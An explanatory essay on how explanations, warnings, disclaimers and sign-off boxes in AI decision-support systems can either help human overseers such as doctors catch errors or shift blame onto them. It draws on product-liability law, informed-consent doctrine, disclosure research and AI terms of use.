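# When explanations, warnings and sign-offs shift blame instead of informing human overseers

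## What it means to inform an overseer and what it means to shift blame

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to check what an AI system recommends or does, and to step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. But the overseer can also be held to account afterwards. The notices, explanations and approval buttons on the overseer's screen can help prevent harm or help assign blame, but they do not always do both.

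Suppose a decision-support system processes the coded electronic record of a patient with diabetes and recommends starting insulin. Below the recommendation, the doctor sees a short explanation listing the blood-sugar results that weighed most, and a box labelled "I have reviewed this recommendation". The doctor must tick the box before the order goes to the pharmacy. The insulin recommendation comes from *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024); the explanation and the box are additions for illustration. Lawton and colleagues point out that the doctor may not know that such a system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Guidance from the National Health Service in England nonetheless requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and warns that the law may hold the professional accountable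 for it.

### The people and the devices

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system and sells or releases it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital, and it usually employs the overseer. The overseer's job is to check, approve, correct or stop what the system recommends or does. The overseer may work at the screen or at some remove from it. In radiology, Gaube and colleagues count both a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient and a senior colleague who audits decisions as overseers. The patient is the person affected, who never sees the screen.

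Four devices come up repeatedly. A warning is a statement that a product or action carries a particular danger, meant to change what the reader does, as in "less accurate for patients on dialysis". A disclaimer is a statement that its author does not vouch for something or does not accept liability for it, as in "for information only; the clinician remains responsible for treatment". The two are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same line of small print.

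An explanation is information offered as the reason for a system's output. Many are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output, and they may not match how the system reached that output. The doctor's list of blood-sugar results could look sensible and still misdescribe what drove the recommendation. The tick box is a sign-off, a recorded human approval that a decision or action needs before it can go ahead. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, class the most basic kind of sign-off as "trivial monitoring", because the person can only let the process continue or halt it. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. A planner that offers several routes gives the driver a real choice.

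### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the recommendation was wrong, the doctor ticked the box, and the patient came to harm. Asking who was responsible combines several questions.

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call people causally responsible for an outcome when something they did is a key part of the explanation for it. They build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The doctor's tick, the developer's choice of training data and the hospital's decision to buy all qualify. For moral responsibility, they also require that the person's role included guarding against this kind of harm and that the person was able to do so, which includes having access to the relevant facts. The doctor clearly has the role, but it is doubtful that the doctor had the facts if nobody mentioned the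 accuracy gap.

Answerability means owing other people one's reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish it from blame by the replies open to the person who must answer. A doctor can offer a justification, denying any wrongdoing, or an excuse, admitting the mistake but arguing that blame would be unfair, perhaps because no reasonable doctor could have known. Blame is fitting only if both replies fail, so on their account someone in charge of an AI agent can owe an answer without being at fault.

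Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. Liability and moral blame are distinct, and a person can bear either one without the other. For example, a developer may deserve plenty of blame but owe nothing because a contract exempts them.

Blame transfer is a change, intended or not, in whom people blame or hold liable after harm. It is easier to trace in money than in moral judgement. If a court fixes the total compensation, any amount the doctor's side pays reduces what the developer has to pay. Moral responsibility "is not a pie", as Baum and colleagues put it, and two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. More blame for the overseer therefore does not prove that anyone else is blamed less, so a study of blame has to measure each party separately.

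In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation came with six possible actions, and for some participants a support system greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants left with a single action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, but they did not rate the developer as correspondingly more responsible. The study covers only how responsible overseers feel, which may be a poor guide to how an employer or a court would treat them.

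### Crumple zones, sinks and laundering

Three technical terms describe different ways responsibility can be misplaced, but writers sometimes use them interchangeably.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title phrase for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the Three Mile Island meltdown and the loss of Air France Flight 447, and she focuses on public perception of fault rather than legal liability. She argues that the term means more than "scapegoat" because the structure of a system can produce the effect without anyone intending it. For example, if certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long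 as it hands back control within the specified time, only the pilot can be found to have failed. Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer and its software.

The legal counterpart is the "liability sink". Lawton and colleagues use the term for clinicians who bear legal liability for an AI recommendation despite having no part in how the system reached it. They take the image from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Some lawyers, including Htin in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prefer "liability sponge".

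Agency laundering, the term of Rubel and colleagues, names something that a person or organisation does. On their definition, a party launders its agency when it

1. is morally responsible for some domain,
2. gives another person, process or machine a causal role in that domain,
3. credits that other thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
4. thereby obscures how much it caused itself, and
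5. as a result fails to account properly for what happened.

Their model case is a department chair who wants to abolish a subfield and has the authority to do it alone. The chair instead appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing, then tells the people angered by the decision that the committee made it.

A moral crumple zone or a liability sink requires a person who takes the blame or bears the cost. Laundering can happen without such a person, as Rubel and colleagues find in Facebook's response to the discovery that its advertising system let advertisers target anti-Semitic categories. The company pointed to an algorithm, and no employee took the blame. Conversely, a doctor could become a liability sink even if the developer answered every question fully and frankly, because the law happens to make doctors the easiest people to sue.

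### A measure with two parts

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why a lawmaker might put a human into an automated process. One is to correct errors, and another is to have someone "to allocate liability or censure" to. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which role they have in mind, and when they don't, nobody can tell whether adding the human worked. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says that adding a human should not serve "as a means to deflect accountability".

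For the correcting role there are two numbers to collect. The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the overseer catches. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Both are necessary, because a doctor who refused every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, bring in signal detection theory here, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. The usual index of the first is

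d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the overseer is better at telling bad recommendations from good ones.

Several terms describe how people miss a system's errors. Overreliance is following a system's output when it is wrong. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it is usually right. For example, a doctor may stop opening patients' notes because the last two hundred recommendations were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence, as when a doctor has a doubt about a patient's kidney function and lets the recommendation settle it.

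An explanation, warning or sign-off informs an overseer to the extent that it raises the detection rate without an offsetting rise in false rejections. It shifts blame to the extent that it changes who pays or is blamed after harm.

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Without an explanation, the overseer catches 20 of the 50 errors and also rejects 19 of the 950 sound recommendations. Each missed error leads to £10,000 in compensation, and the overseer's share of liability is 30%. When the developer adds an explanation, the overseer still catches 20 errors, but courts now reason that the overseer could plainly see the grounds for the recommendation, and the overseer's share of liability rises to 80%. In a variant, the explanation is better and the overseer catches 40 errors.

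| | No explanation | Explanation, 20 caught | Explanation, 40 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Total compensation | £300,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| Overseer's share | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Overseer pays | £90,000 | £240,000 | £80,000 |
| Developer and deployer pay | £210,000 | £60,000 | £20,000 |

In the middle column, patients are no safer and £150,000 of cost has moved to the overseer. In the right-hand column, the overseer carries the same 80% share of the cost of every harm that gets through, but so few get through that the overseer pays slightly less than at the start. The overseer breaks even at 39 errors caught, and below that would have been better off without the explanation.

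Shifting blame to the overseer also weakens the incentive to inform them. Before the transfer, helping the overseer catch 20 more errors would have saved the developer and deployer £140,000. Once the overseer carries 80%, the same improvement would save the developer and deployer only £40,000.

False rejections matter because an explanation could get the overseer to catch 40 errors just by making them warier. If d′ stayed at 1.8, that would mean rejecting about 160 sound recommendations instead of 19. This might still be worthwhile if a missed error does more than about seven times the damage of a wrong rejection, but the overseer would be no better at telling good advice from bad. Crootof and colleagues note that in skin cancer screening, too, catching more cancerous lesions typically means flagging more harmless ones.

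### Four combinations

Detection and blame can change independently. The explanation in the middle column transfers liability without informing the overseer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar medical case, in which a chatbot recommends medicines the patient should not have and the blame falls on the nurse, whose job has become catching such errors. A precise warning often both informs and transfers liability. A doctor who reads "less accurate for patients on dialysis" can order another test, and a doctor who ignores it will find it harder to plead ignorance. The same warning informs without transferring liability if the developer has agreed to pay for the system's errors whether or not the doctor heeded it. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of every page does neither if doctors have stopped noticing it and courts give it no weight.

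Blame can also move away from the overseer. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants who were permitted only one action made the most accurate decisions and felt the least responsible. Their accuracy is not very surprising, since the support system had removed every wrong action. They also rated their own knowledge lower, so they were probably not better informed.

There is a serious objection to treating the two functions as independent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) ties effective oversight to moral responsibility. An overseer needs to understand the system and have the power to intervene, and much the same conditions make it fair to hold someone responsible. If so, a device that really informs an overseer also gives better grounds for blame, and the two should rise together. That seems right about who deserves blame, but courts, employers and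 newspapers decide who actually gets it, and they may react to the fact that an explanation was on the screen without asking whether it helped anyone. Calling the functions independent means only that one can change without the other, and leaves open how often that happens in practice.

### Function and motive

An explanation or warning can inform an overseer or shift blame regardless of what anyone intended. A design team may add an explanation to help doctors, and a hospital's lawyers may later use it to argue that the doctor had fair notice. Conversely, a company lawyer may list the conditions under which the system performs badly only to have a defence in court, and a doctor who reads the list may catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Elish allows for this when she writes that a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally".

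Motive does matter when judging the people who chose the device. Rubel and colleagues vary their story so that the chair appoints a full committee out of a real commitment to democratic governance. The chair still wants the subfield gone and knows how the vote will go. The outcome is identical, and the chair's part in it may be just as hard to see. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because setting up the committee is now the only thing the chair has to account for. A developer with a useless explanation panel could have either chair's motive, and error counts and court records would look the same in both cases.

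## Product warnings and consent forms

Manufacturers and doctors relied on written notices long before AI developers did. Courts have decided how far warning labels protect manufacturers, and psychologists have measured how much the labels help users. In American law, an adequate warning could for a time defeat a lawsuit over a dangerous design, but courts later removed most of that protection.

### How a warning became a defence

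The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes Restatements, which set out the common law of the American states as rules with comments. Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts often do. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, made sellers liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken every possible care. Under comment j to that section, a seller who had given a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe when the warning was followed was not defective.

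Silverglate writes in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts* that this gave manufacturers a foothold. According to Hanson and Kysar (1999), courts read the comment to mean that an adequate warning ruled out any separate scrutiny of the design. Under that reading, a user who slipped while using a power saw sold without a guard could lose the case because a label told users to keep their hands away from the blade, even if a guard would have cost a few dollars. The label would shift the cost of the injury from the maker to the user, whether or not any user had read it.

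The same assumption about readers could also help the injured person. If a seller gave no warning, or a poor one, the victim has to show that a good one would have made a difference, which is hard to prove after the fact. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, reports that most courts presume the victim would have followed a good warning unless the seller shows otherwise. This "heeding presumption" pushes sellers to disclose dangers, whereas comment j let a seller who had disclosed a danger leave it in the product.

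### The retreat from comment j

In October 1970 Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury in Massachusetts, volunteered to fill in on a rubbish truck. Ten minutes into the shift he pulled the lever that started the compacting blade. He heard the engine get louder, assumed the truck was about to move and jumped onto the rear step. He lost his balance, and the blade cut off his left foot.

The makers argued in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978) that the danger was obvious and that a designer's main duty is to warn. The jury had cleared them of failing to warn, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court still upheld the verdict against them. Uloth had presented testimony about several available safety devices, such as side steps for the workers and a control that stops the blade when the operator lets go. The court wrote that if a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury,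 "the designer may not avoid liability by simply warning of the possible injury".

The court gave two reasons why warnings fall short. First, a warning does little against instinct, forgetfulness or a moment's inattention, and guarding against those is much of what safety devices are for. Second, a worker may have to use the dangerous machine or leave the job, so knowing about the danger does not give the worker a choice. The second reason applies to many overseers of AI systems. A doctor whose hospital has bought a decision-support system usually cannot refuse to use it, even if a notice is candid about its accuracy. The court did not excuse careless or reckless conduct, which it distinguished from momentary lapses.

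Uloth had received no instructions or warnings about the blade. The Texas Supreme Court considered a much better warning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and injured him. A red and yellow label on the tyre showed a worker flying through the air and warned users never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it during inflation. Martinez did both, and he did not claim that the label was inadequate. He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the wire hoop that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich's own expert testified that the existing bead could break at 60 pounds per square inch on a mismatched rim, while the alternative would hold until at least 130. A competitor had started using the stronger type in 1977.

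Martinez knew that the combination was dangerous, but he did not know that he was working with it. A 16-inch tyre had just come off the rim, so he assumed the rim was also 16 inches. The manufacturer had marked the rim's size in small letters on the inner side, where dirt hid it. The label also told users to inflate tyres in a safety cage or with an extension hose, but there was no evidence that his employer had provided either. Similarly, an overseer can know from a warning that a system is sometimes wrong but have no way to tell which recommendation is wrong.

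The court ruled for Martinez five to four. The majority rejected comment j and held that a warning is one factor for the jury to weigh alongside the safer design. Justice Hecht's dissent also rejected comment j, but argued that this warning had worked, since only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a tyre with such a label, whereas Goodrich had faced more than thirty claims over tyres without the picture. The record does not show how many tyres of each kind were in use or for how long, so this comparison is not good evidence. Hecht also pointed out that the stronger bead would only reduce the risk, since a mechanic could keep pumping, and that careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Still, the stronger bead would have protected a man who had misidentified the rim and whom the label failed to protect.

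Both sides in the Texas court claimed support from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which the American Law Institute finished in 1997. Comment l to its section 2 replaces comment j. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum of such risks". If no reasonable alternative design exists, adequate instructions and warnings will normally be enough. The comment's illustration, a worker who loses a foot in a rubbish truck, comes from Uloth's case. The retreat extended beyond Massachusetts and Texas. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a District of Columbia case in which a milling machine crushed a man's foot and leg. The manufacturer had told workers to stay ten feet away, but the court upheld $16.7 million in damages.

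Comment l therefore leaves a warning with some power to shift liability, but mostly for dangers that the maker could not reasonably remove.

### Latin, Viscusi and the trouble with readers

The drafters of the Third Restatement called comment j "unfortunate language" and cited the law professor Howard Latin among its critics. According to Hanson and Kysar's summary of his 1994 article, *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*, Latin thought comment j assumed a consumer who reads every warning, works out the risk and chooses accordingly. He proposed a different model, in which consumers make mistakes and have moments of inattention.

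Many people never read the warning, because they cannot read well, have too much to read or rely on someone else such as a doctor. Those who do read it judge the danger largely by their own experience. Since most uses of most products end safely, they take their own safe record as typical and expect it to continue. A buyer who finds the warning inside the package has already decided that the product is good, and tends to discount anything that suggests otherwise. People are also overconfident about avoiding accidents, which they blame on other people's poor judgement. They undervalue precautions that reduce a risk without eliminating it, and most label instructions are precautions of this kind. Latin accepted that some biases make people exaggerate danger, but concluded that consumers underestimate most product risks most of the time.

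Trusting a product because it has been safe so far closely resembles automation complacency.

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, agreed that people often fail to read warnings, suffer from information overload and overrate their own skill. But he thought these problems came from badly made warnings and that better warnings could fix them. He also cited evidence that people overestimate small and well-publicised risks, in which case more alarming labels would scare them away from useful products. He valued warnings because they leave the choice to the individual.

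Viscusi took an experiment on household bleach as a sign that warning labels can work. Among people who saw no warning, 16% knew not to mix bleach with toilet-bowl cleaner, compared with 23% of those who saw the label of Clorox, the leading American brand. Hanson and Kysar reply that more than three quarters of the people who saw the label still did not know. Both are right, since the label informed a few people, but comment j would have let the seller assume that it had informed everyone.

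Hindsight makes the problem worse. According to a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), producers looking back on an accident remember the care that went into the design and see no ambiguity in the instructions and warnings, so it seems obvious to them what the user should have done.

### When almost any warning can look inadequate

Injured people can challenge a product's warning as well as its design, and some scholars think warnings have become too easy to challenge. Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Third Restatement's rules on products, called the law of failure to warn an "empty shell" in 1990 and returned to the subject in *Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015). An injured person who challenges a design normally has to identify a reasonable alternative, but in many courts someone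 who challenges a warning only has to claim that it was inadequate, without specifying what it should have included.

Twerski and Henderson use a Maryland case from 1975 as their example. A teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the burst of flame burned her friend. The cologne had been on sale for 27 years without an accident, and its vapour caught fire only within a quarter of an inch of a flame. Maryland's highest court nevertheless restored a jury's award to the friend, holding that the maker should have warned about flammability. Twerski and Henderson argue that a label in large red letters would have greatly exaggerated the danger, and that the girls would probably not have read small ones. They would require plaintiffs to propose a specific "reasonable alternative warning". Courts could then presume that people would have heeded it, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

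This would force courts to compare what happened with what would have happened under a specific, better warning. The same comparison is the right way to decide whether a notice informs an overseer.

Part of the motive for the proposal is fear of over-warning. If sellers can lose in court only for warning too little, they have a reason to warn too much. Bexis (2014), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collects rulings on over-warning. In one, *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court wrote that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item". Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser recount in *Efficient Warnings* (2019) that American law first required warnings on products without an immediate danger in 1966, when cigarette packs had to carry them, and that warnings became widespread only in the 1980s.

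Geistfeld defends the existing approach by looking at what sellers do without it. Suppose some people who live in flats want to buy a gas barbecue to use indoors, and the maker knows that a gas leak in a closed room could cause an explosion. Warning them would lose sales, so a maker who faces no liability has good reason to keep quiet. Geistfeld argues that juries can judge well enough whether a warning is adequate, and that without the heeding presumption many victims of undisclosed risks could never win. Over-warning is a real problem, but weakening liability to prevent it would again give sellers a reason to hide risks.

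### Whether warnings change behaviour

In 1984 the engineer Roger McCarthy and colleagues reviewed several hundred publications and concluded that warnings on products had no measurable effect on people's behavior or on safety. In court, a manufacturer that had given no warning could use this finding to argue that one would have made no difference, while a person injured by a product with a warning could use it to argue that the manufacturer should never have relied on the warning.

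Later experiments do not support such a bleak conclusion. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, more than three times as many effect sizes as any earlier meta-analysis. It separates labels that explain how to use a product safely from labels that urge people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes. For each kind, it reports the average correlation between the warning and five outcomes.

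| Outcome | Safe-use labels | Labels urging people to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .35 | .32 |
| Comprehension | .29 | .37 |
| Recall | .32 | .31 |
| Judgement | .21 | .22 |
| Behaviour | .39 | .18 |

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means that knowing one tells you the other exactly. Suppose half of a group gets a warning, and half of the whole group behaves safely. A correlation of .39 then means that about 70% of the warned people behave safely, compared with about 30% of the others. With a correlation of .18, the figures are 59% and 41%. So the better kind of label helps a good deal, but in this example about 30% of the people warned still behave unsafely.

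Safe-use labels affect behaviour more than comprehension. The figures for the two effects probably come from different studies, not from one group of people followed from reading to acting. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people can follow an instruction to wear gloves without understanding the chemistry. Giving up a pleasure or a habit is harder, even for somebody who understands the danger.

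If the pattern carries over to overseers, a notice such as "check kidney function before accepting a dose" should work better than a general reminder not to rely too heavily on the system, but data about consumer products can't show this directly. The meta-analysis also does not show how often people who heeded a warning avoided something harmless, which is the counterpart of a false rejection.

Whether people comply with a warning depends heavily on how much effort it takes. In a field experiment in the 1980s, Michael Wogalter and colleagues put up a sign telling people not to use a certain door. Nearly everyone obeyed when another door was right beside it, and almost nobody did when the alternative was 200 feet away. To follow the label, Martinez would have needed equipment that his workshop may not have had. An instruction to verify every recommendation against the patient's notes is similarly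 hard to follow for a doctor with a full waiting room.

People tend to look for warnings less on products they know and think of as safe, as Latin's argument would predict. In the 2017 meta-analysis, how often people saw the label had a small effect (*r* = .12), while preparing them for it through a wider campaign with the same message had a much larger one (*r* = .49). This suggests that training overseers to expect a warning may work better than repeating it on every screen, as chatbot makers do with the line about possible mistakes.

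### Informed consent and the signed form

Medicine has the most developed practice of recording disclosure with a signature. The doctrine of informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient about the proposed treatment, its significant risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and then to get the patient's agreement. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a leading American case, a nineteen-year-old became paralysed after a back operation. The surgeon had not mentioned that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Other American courts ask instead what a reasonable doctor would disclose. In 2015, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court moved to a patient-based test.

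Under *Canterbury*, a patient also has to show that a sensible person who knew about the risk would have refused the treatment. The patient gets no equivalent of the heeding presumption, so a doctor who said too little is harder to sue than a manufacturer who did the same.

Informed consent doctrine requires a conversation, but a signed form is much easier to prove in court. A patient who never agreed to an operation can sue for battery, and a signature is strong evidence against that claim. Some states also treat the form as evidence that the disclosure was adequate. In Texas, a panel of doctors and lawyers lists the risks that doctors must disclose for particular procedures. If the patient signs a form covering those risks, courts presume that the doctor met the duty to inform. Without such a form, they generally presume that the doctor did not. The patient can try to rebut the presumption,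 but the doctor benefits from it without having to show that the patient understood the risks.

Patients often understand little of what they consent to. In 1980 Barrie Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for treatment. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, and only 55% could name even one major risk. Forty per cent said they had read the form carefully. Most thought the forms were comprehensible, and most also believed the forms were meant to protect the doctor. That belief gives patients a good reason not to read the forms, though it does not prove that doctors used them to protect themselves.

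A test the next day partly measures memory, so some of these patients may have understood more when they signed. But later work has found similar gaps. In 2015, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of clinical trial participants. About three quarters understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood that chance decided which treatment they got. Doctors can improve understanding by asking patients to repeat the main points in their own words, though perhaps not by much. In a randomised trial in American veterans' hospitals, Aaron Fink and colleagues found that this method raised average comprehension scores from about 68% to 71%. It took staff around four extra minutes per patient.

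A signature can therefore strengthen a doctor's defence against a claim of non-disclosure even when the patient understood only part of the form. It does not excuse careless treatment. A tick box that reads "I have reviewed this recommendation" could easily become the same kind of evidence, because it records that a review took place but not how good the review was.

### Whether disclosure is the problem

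Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think the trouble extends well beyond medicine. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require one party to give another standard information, on subjects ranging from pawnshops to dog breeders. They conclude from the empirical literature that such rules regularly fail to improve decisions. For a rule to succeed, lawmakers must choose the right information, the discloser must present it properly, and the reader must notice, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. They also argue that disclosure rules do harm, partly because lawmakers who pass one feel they have dealt with the problem and do not look for a better remedy.

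*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, distinguishes the overload problem, in which one disclosure contains too much, from the accumulation problem, in which readers face too many disclosures. An American consumer agency designed a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower completing a real mortgage gets at least fifty forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages. No single agency can shorten the pile, and each new disclosure rule leaves readers with less attention for the others. Similarly, an AI warning that tests well alone may fail on a screen that already has a dozen others.

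Ben-Shahar and Schneider think a technique that does not work need not be replaced. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, disputes how widely it fails. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, he accepts much of their evidence on informed consent and consumer loans, but points to fuel-economy figures for cars, energy labels and company accounts. These seem to work at least partly because companies change their conduct when the figures become public, or because investors and regulators have the time and skill to read them. Published error rates for an AI system might similarly help by influencing what hospitals buy, even if no doctor looks at them on the ward.

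Lauren Willis, another law professor, accepts that disclosure fails but blames the law around it. In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, published in The Regulatory Review, she calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". She argues that people lose out because the law lets a company use disclosure to take away their rights, including the right to sue over a defective product. Removing the notice would leave the company just as free to exploit its customers. Her remedy is to stop notices from taking away rights, and she has proposed elsewhere that firms should have to show that their customers understand what they are buying.

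The history of comment j supports Willis. After the retreat in *Uloth* and *Martinez*, manufacturers still had a duty to warn and could lose in court for saying too little, but a label no longer excused a bad design. A legal system can therefore keep whatever information a warning provides while removing much of the warning's power to shift liability. But if warnings offer little protection, sellers may add more of them in the hope that something will help, which is why Viscusi wanted a standard vocabulary for warnings and legal protection for companies that used it.

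Some defenders of informed consent would say that disclosure should not be judged by how many decisions it changes. In their view, a doctor who conceals a risk wrongs the patient even if the patient would have agreed anyway, because the decision was the patient's to make. Britain's highest court came close to this view in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not warned a patient of a 1% to 2% risk, and she suffered the harm. She accepted that she might have had the same operation later, at the same risk. The court still awarded her damages, by three judges to two, largely to give some force to her right to choose.

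This is a good argument for giving people information, and it counters Ben-Shahar and Schneider's suggestion that abandoning disclosure would lose nothing. But it does little to justify letting a signature protect the doctor, since a patient who did not understand the form made no informed choice for the law to respect. It also applies only weakly to overseers because, unlike a patient signing a consent form, a doctor who reads a warning about an AI system is deciding about risks to someone else's body. The patient gains nothing if the doctor had a chance to be careful and did not use it.

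### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice can fail to help its reader. It can also change the behaviour of the person who gives it, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005. Their experiment, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used 147 students at an American university. Some estimated the value of the coins in six glass jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a suggested figure.

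The experimenters varied the advisers' pay across three conditions. In one, advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the guess was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Estimators learned about the conflict in only one of those two conditions.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict kept hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
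| Average suggestion | about $16.50 | about $20 | about $24 |
| Average estimate | about $14 | about $17 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest increased the bias in the advice by about $4. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between their estimates and the advisers' suggestions grew from roughly $3 to $6. This was too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates still rose. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

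Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect the other person to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The second is more worrying for AI developers. A company that has told doctors its system makes mistakes may feel less obliged to reduce them, even if its lawyers never intended the notice as a shield. The experiment did not test this, though. It involved students, small sums and one-off dealings, whereas a developer with repeat customers has a reputation to protect.

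The effect also depends on whether the adviser can avoid a conflict of interest. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice as a result.

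## Disclaimers and contracts for AI products

Most chatbots display a short warning near the text box and have terms of use that people accept by using the product. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, the warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

The terms usually go further than the warning on the screen. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, a version of OpenAI's terms dated 5 March 2026 makes any use of the output "at your sole risk" and has users agree not to rely on it as their only source of truth. The on-screen warning only advises users to check the output, while the terms make checking closer to a promise. OpenAI can therefore answer a user who acted on an unchecked error by pointing to the agreement.

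Microsoft's terms for its AI assistant, Copilot, were blunter. The version dated 24 October 2025 included the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. After users noticed the line in 2026, Microsoft confirmed that the wording needed updating, as ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reported. The line never applied to business customers, who have separate terms, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* pointed out. A doctor could therefore use Copilot under one set of terms at work and another at home.

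Microsoft also has users confirm, by using Copilot, that they have "read, understood, and agree to these Terms". Comment j let a seller assume that buyers had read a warning, while this clause has buyers state that they have read it.

Marketing often undermines disclaimers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that a company that promotes its system as reliable can suppress the scepticism its disclaimer is meant to raise. Regulators sometimes intervene. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission objected that it had marketed a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

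### Why a general disclaimer carries little information

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the same notice appears under every one. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that it carries the notice, is

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(notice) = 1 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.05.

That is the same 5% as before. The notice may correct someone who thought the system was never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone find the 50 errors.

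Now suppose the system marks only its low-confidence answers, which include 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. About 30% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. A doctor with time to check 135 answers would find 40 errors by checking the marked ones, but about seven by checking 135 at random.

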